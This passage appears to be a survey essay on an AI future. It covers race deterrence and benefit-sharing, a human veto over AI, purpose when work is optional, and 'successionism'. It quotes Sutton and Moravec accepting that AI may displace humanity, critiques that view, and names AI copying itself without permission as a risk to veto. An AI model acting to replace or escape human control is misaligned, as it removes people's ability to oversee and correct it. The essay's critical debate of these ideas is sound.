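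Wright replies that a race could be most dangerous near the end. He cites a paper in which Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a country falling behind might attack its rival's data centres. Suppose such a country sees a 60% chance of losing the race and thinks it would then lose 100 units of whatever it values. Its expected loss from waiting is 60. If an attack would lead to a war in which it lost 50, attacking looks better. An agreement to share AI's benefits might reduce the loss from being beaten to 40. The expected loss from waiting would then be 24, so the country would have no reason to attack.

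This supports Wright's view that enemies can gain from a deal without liking each other. It also shows why Rozenshtein is right to ask about institutions, because the winner would have to keep its promise after becoming too strong for anyone to punish. People would face the same problem with a self-sufficient AI that had promised to look after them.

Wright is somewhat encouraged that the United States and China agreed in 2026 to official talks on AI safety. He attributes the agreement to alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The talks concentrate on what criminals or other third parties might do with AI, so they are still far from an agreement to slow down.

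Broad ownership of AI would give people an income, and shares usually come with votes. But millions of small shareholders rarely control a company, because each has little reason to study its affairs. Customers have some influence too, and Wright hopes they will choose models that challenge them, much as people pay a personal trainer to make them uncomfortable. That influence would last only as long as AI's makers needed customers.

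A human veto over major decisions could become hard to use if people approved everything AI recommended for long enough. British monarchs can still formally reject laws, but none has done so since 1708, and one who tried now would cause a constitutional crisis. People would also have to understand what they were approving, and Wright expects companies to use models that carry out long strategies their owners may not understand. A veto is therefore most useful for simple decisions with large consequences, such as whether an AI may control weapons or copy itself without permission.

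### Purpose when effort is optional

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes AI as a crisis for humanism, which is based on the value and agency of people. If machines do everything better, "from industry to politics to philosophy", it is hard to say what is left for humanity.

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) addresses this problem by assuming that everything else has gone well. Machines are safe, people are rich, and technology can do almost anything physics allows. Much more than paid work would then become unnecessary. A pill could replace exercise, and a machine could give someone a new language without study. Parents might worry that a robot would bring up their child better than they could. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people lose only their jobs.

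Many people think being useful is part of a good life, and there is some evidence that losing a useful role does harm. Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its textile factory closed at the start of the Great Depression. The unemployed had far more free time, yet library borrowing in the village fell by about half. Many villagers seemed to lose the will to do anything.

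But the people of Marienthal were also poor, and they lived in a society that expected them to work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found in German survey data that long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they were already out of work. This suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet other people's expectations, and that this part would disappear if nobody expected anyone to have a job. Retired people can still look back on a working life, however, and many have grandchildren who need them. Nobody has studied a society in which people were never needed.

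Bostrom offers several replies. People could have pleasure and rich experiences, such as the enjoyment of beauty, without being useful. They could also do things for their own sake or take on goals that give them a reason to make an effort, as players do in games. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, use clubs even though they could put the ball in the hole by hand.

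Chess is an encouraging example. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Its players know that a phone could choose better moves, and they would consider using one cheating. Games can't replace every kind of purpose, though. A mathematician can still enjoy working out a proof that AI has already found, but can't be the first to discover that the theorem is true. Someone who went into medicine to save lives might find little comfort in a hospital game where nobody is really ill.

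Love gives people a purpose that better machines can't so easily remove. A child who wants her father at the school play wouldn't accept a more attentive spectator in his place. Bostrom also thinks traditions and promises can give people tasks that only they can do. If a woman asks her grandson to sing at her funeral, a robot with a better voice couldn't carry out her wish. These relationships are the best answer to the fear of uselessness, because one person can be needed by another without being needed by the economy. They would be less help to people who are lonely or who come to prefer the company of machines.

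Wright told Shapira that consciousness is the reason life has meaning, since nothing would matter to beings that couldn't feel pleasure or pain. That explains why a human life would still have value if machines did all the work, but someone can be conscious and still find life empty. A satisfying life may also require some say over the future. People with wonderful games but no influence on how the world was run would live rather like children whose parents never let them grow up.

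### Making way for a successor

Successionists hold that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. They consider how people could live well less important than what comes after them. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes two computer scientists who take this position. Hans Moravec welcomed a "post-biological" world belonging to "the children of our minds". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, accepts that machines may "displace us from existence" but says "we should not resist".

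Sutton argued in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no single body that decides how the world should be run, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power and resources over time.

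Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that people should welcome this or stop trying to influence how it happens. Doctors treat the sick even though everyone eventually dies. People could also change what his first premise describes, and Wright proposes forms of global governance to do so.

Sutton sees the change as a great step from things that copy themselves to things that someone designs. *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* quotes him describing the result as "intelligence that we do understand how it works". That description doesn't fit today's models well, because developers can't reliably read a model's goals. Moravec's comparison with children has a similar weakness. Parents usually have good reason to believe their children have feelings, and they don't expect those children to push them out of the house.

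In his earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that a civilisation of machines might achieve economic and technical wonders without any of its members being conscious. He called this "a Disneyland without children", because nobody would be able to enjoy it. Since nobody can test for consciousness directly, people who made way for such a civilisation might never know that its members were not conscious.

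Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast on life after humanity, tries to answer this objection by calling for a "worthy successor". He and Wright discussed the idea in *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026). Faggella's two main requirements are that the successor be conscious and keep expanding what life can do. In an episode of Faggella's *The Trajectory*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed that the successor be a wiser civilisation that uses AI. People could belong to that civilisation, so it would hardly replace them.

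It is unclear how many people in the AI industry are successionists. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline goes further than the article, which mostly describes people who would accept humanity's replacement if it happened. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes the view's appeal to relief from inner conflict, since people who build something they believe could be disastrous want a story in which they are heroes and the future is good. This may explain why some successionists hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

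A better argument against replacing people is that a successor could flourish without replacing them. Wright thinks people and AI could both do well, and he wants a relationship that benefits both, even if AI comes to play a very large part in government. A reader's comment on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* makes a similar point about forests. The commenter imagines a forest more wonderful than any on Earth. They would gladly replace some poorer forests with it, but not all of them, because variety has value too.

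A civilisation spread through space could also leave people the sunlight that reaches Earth and give up only a tiny fraction of its energy. That argument won't persuade a strict successionist who wants as much machine intelligence as possible, since even that sunlight could support more of it. But anyone who also values variety, or who is unsure whether the machines are conscious, has good reason to want people to stay.
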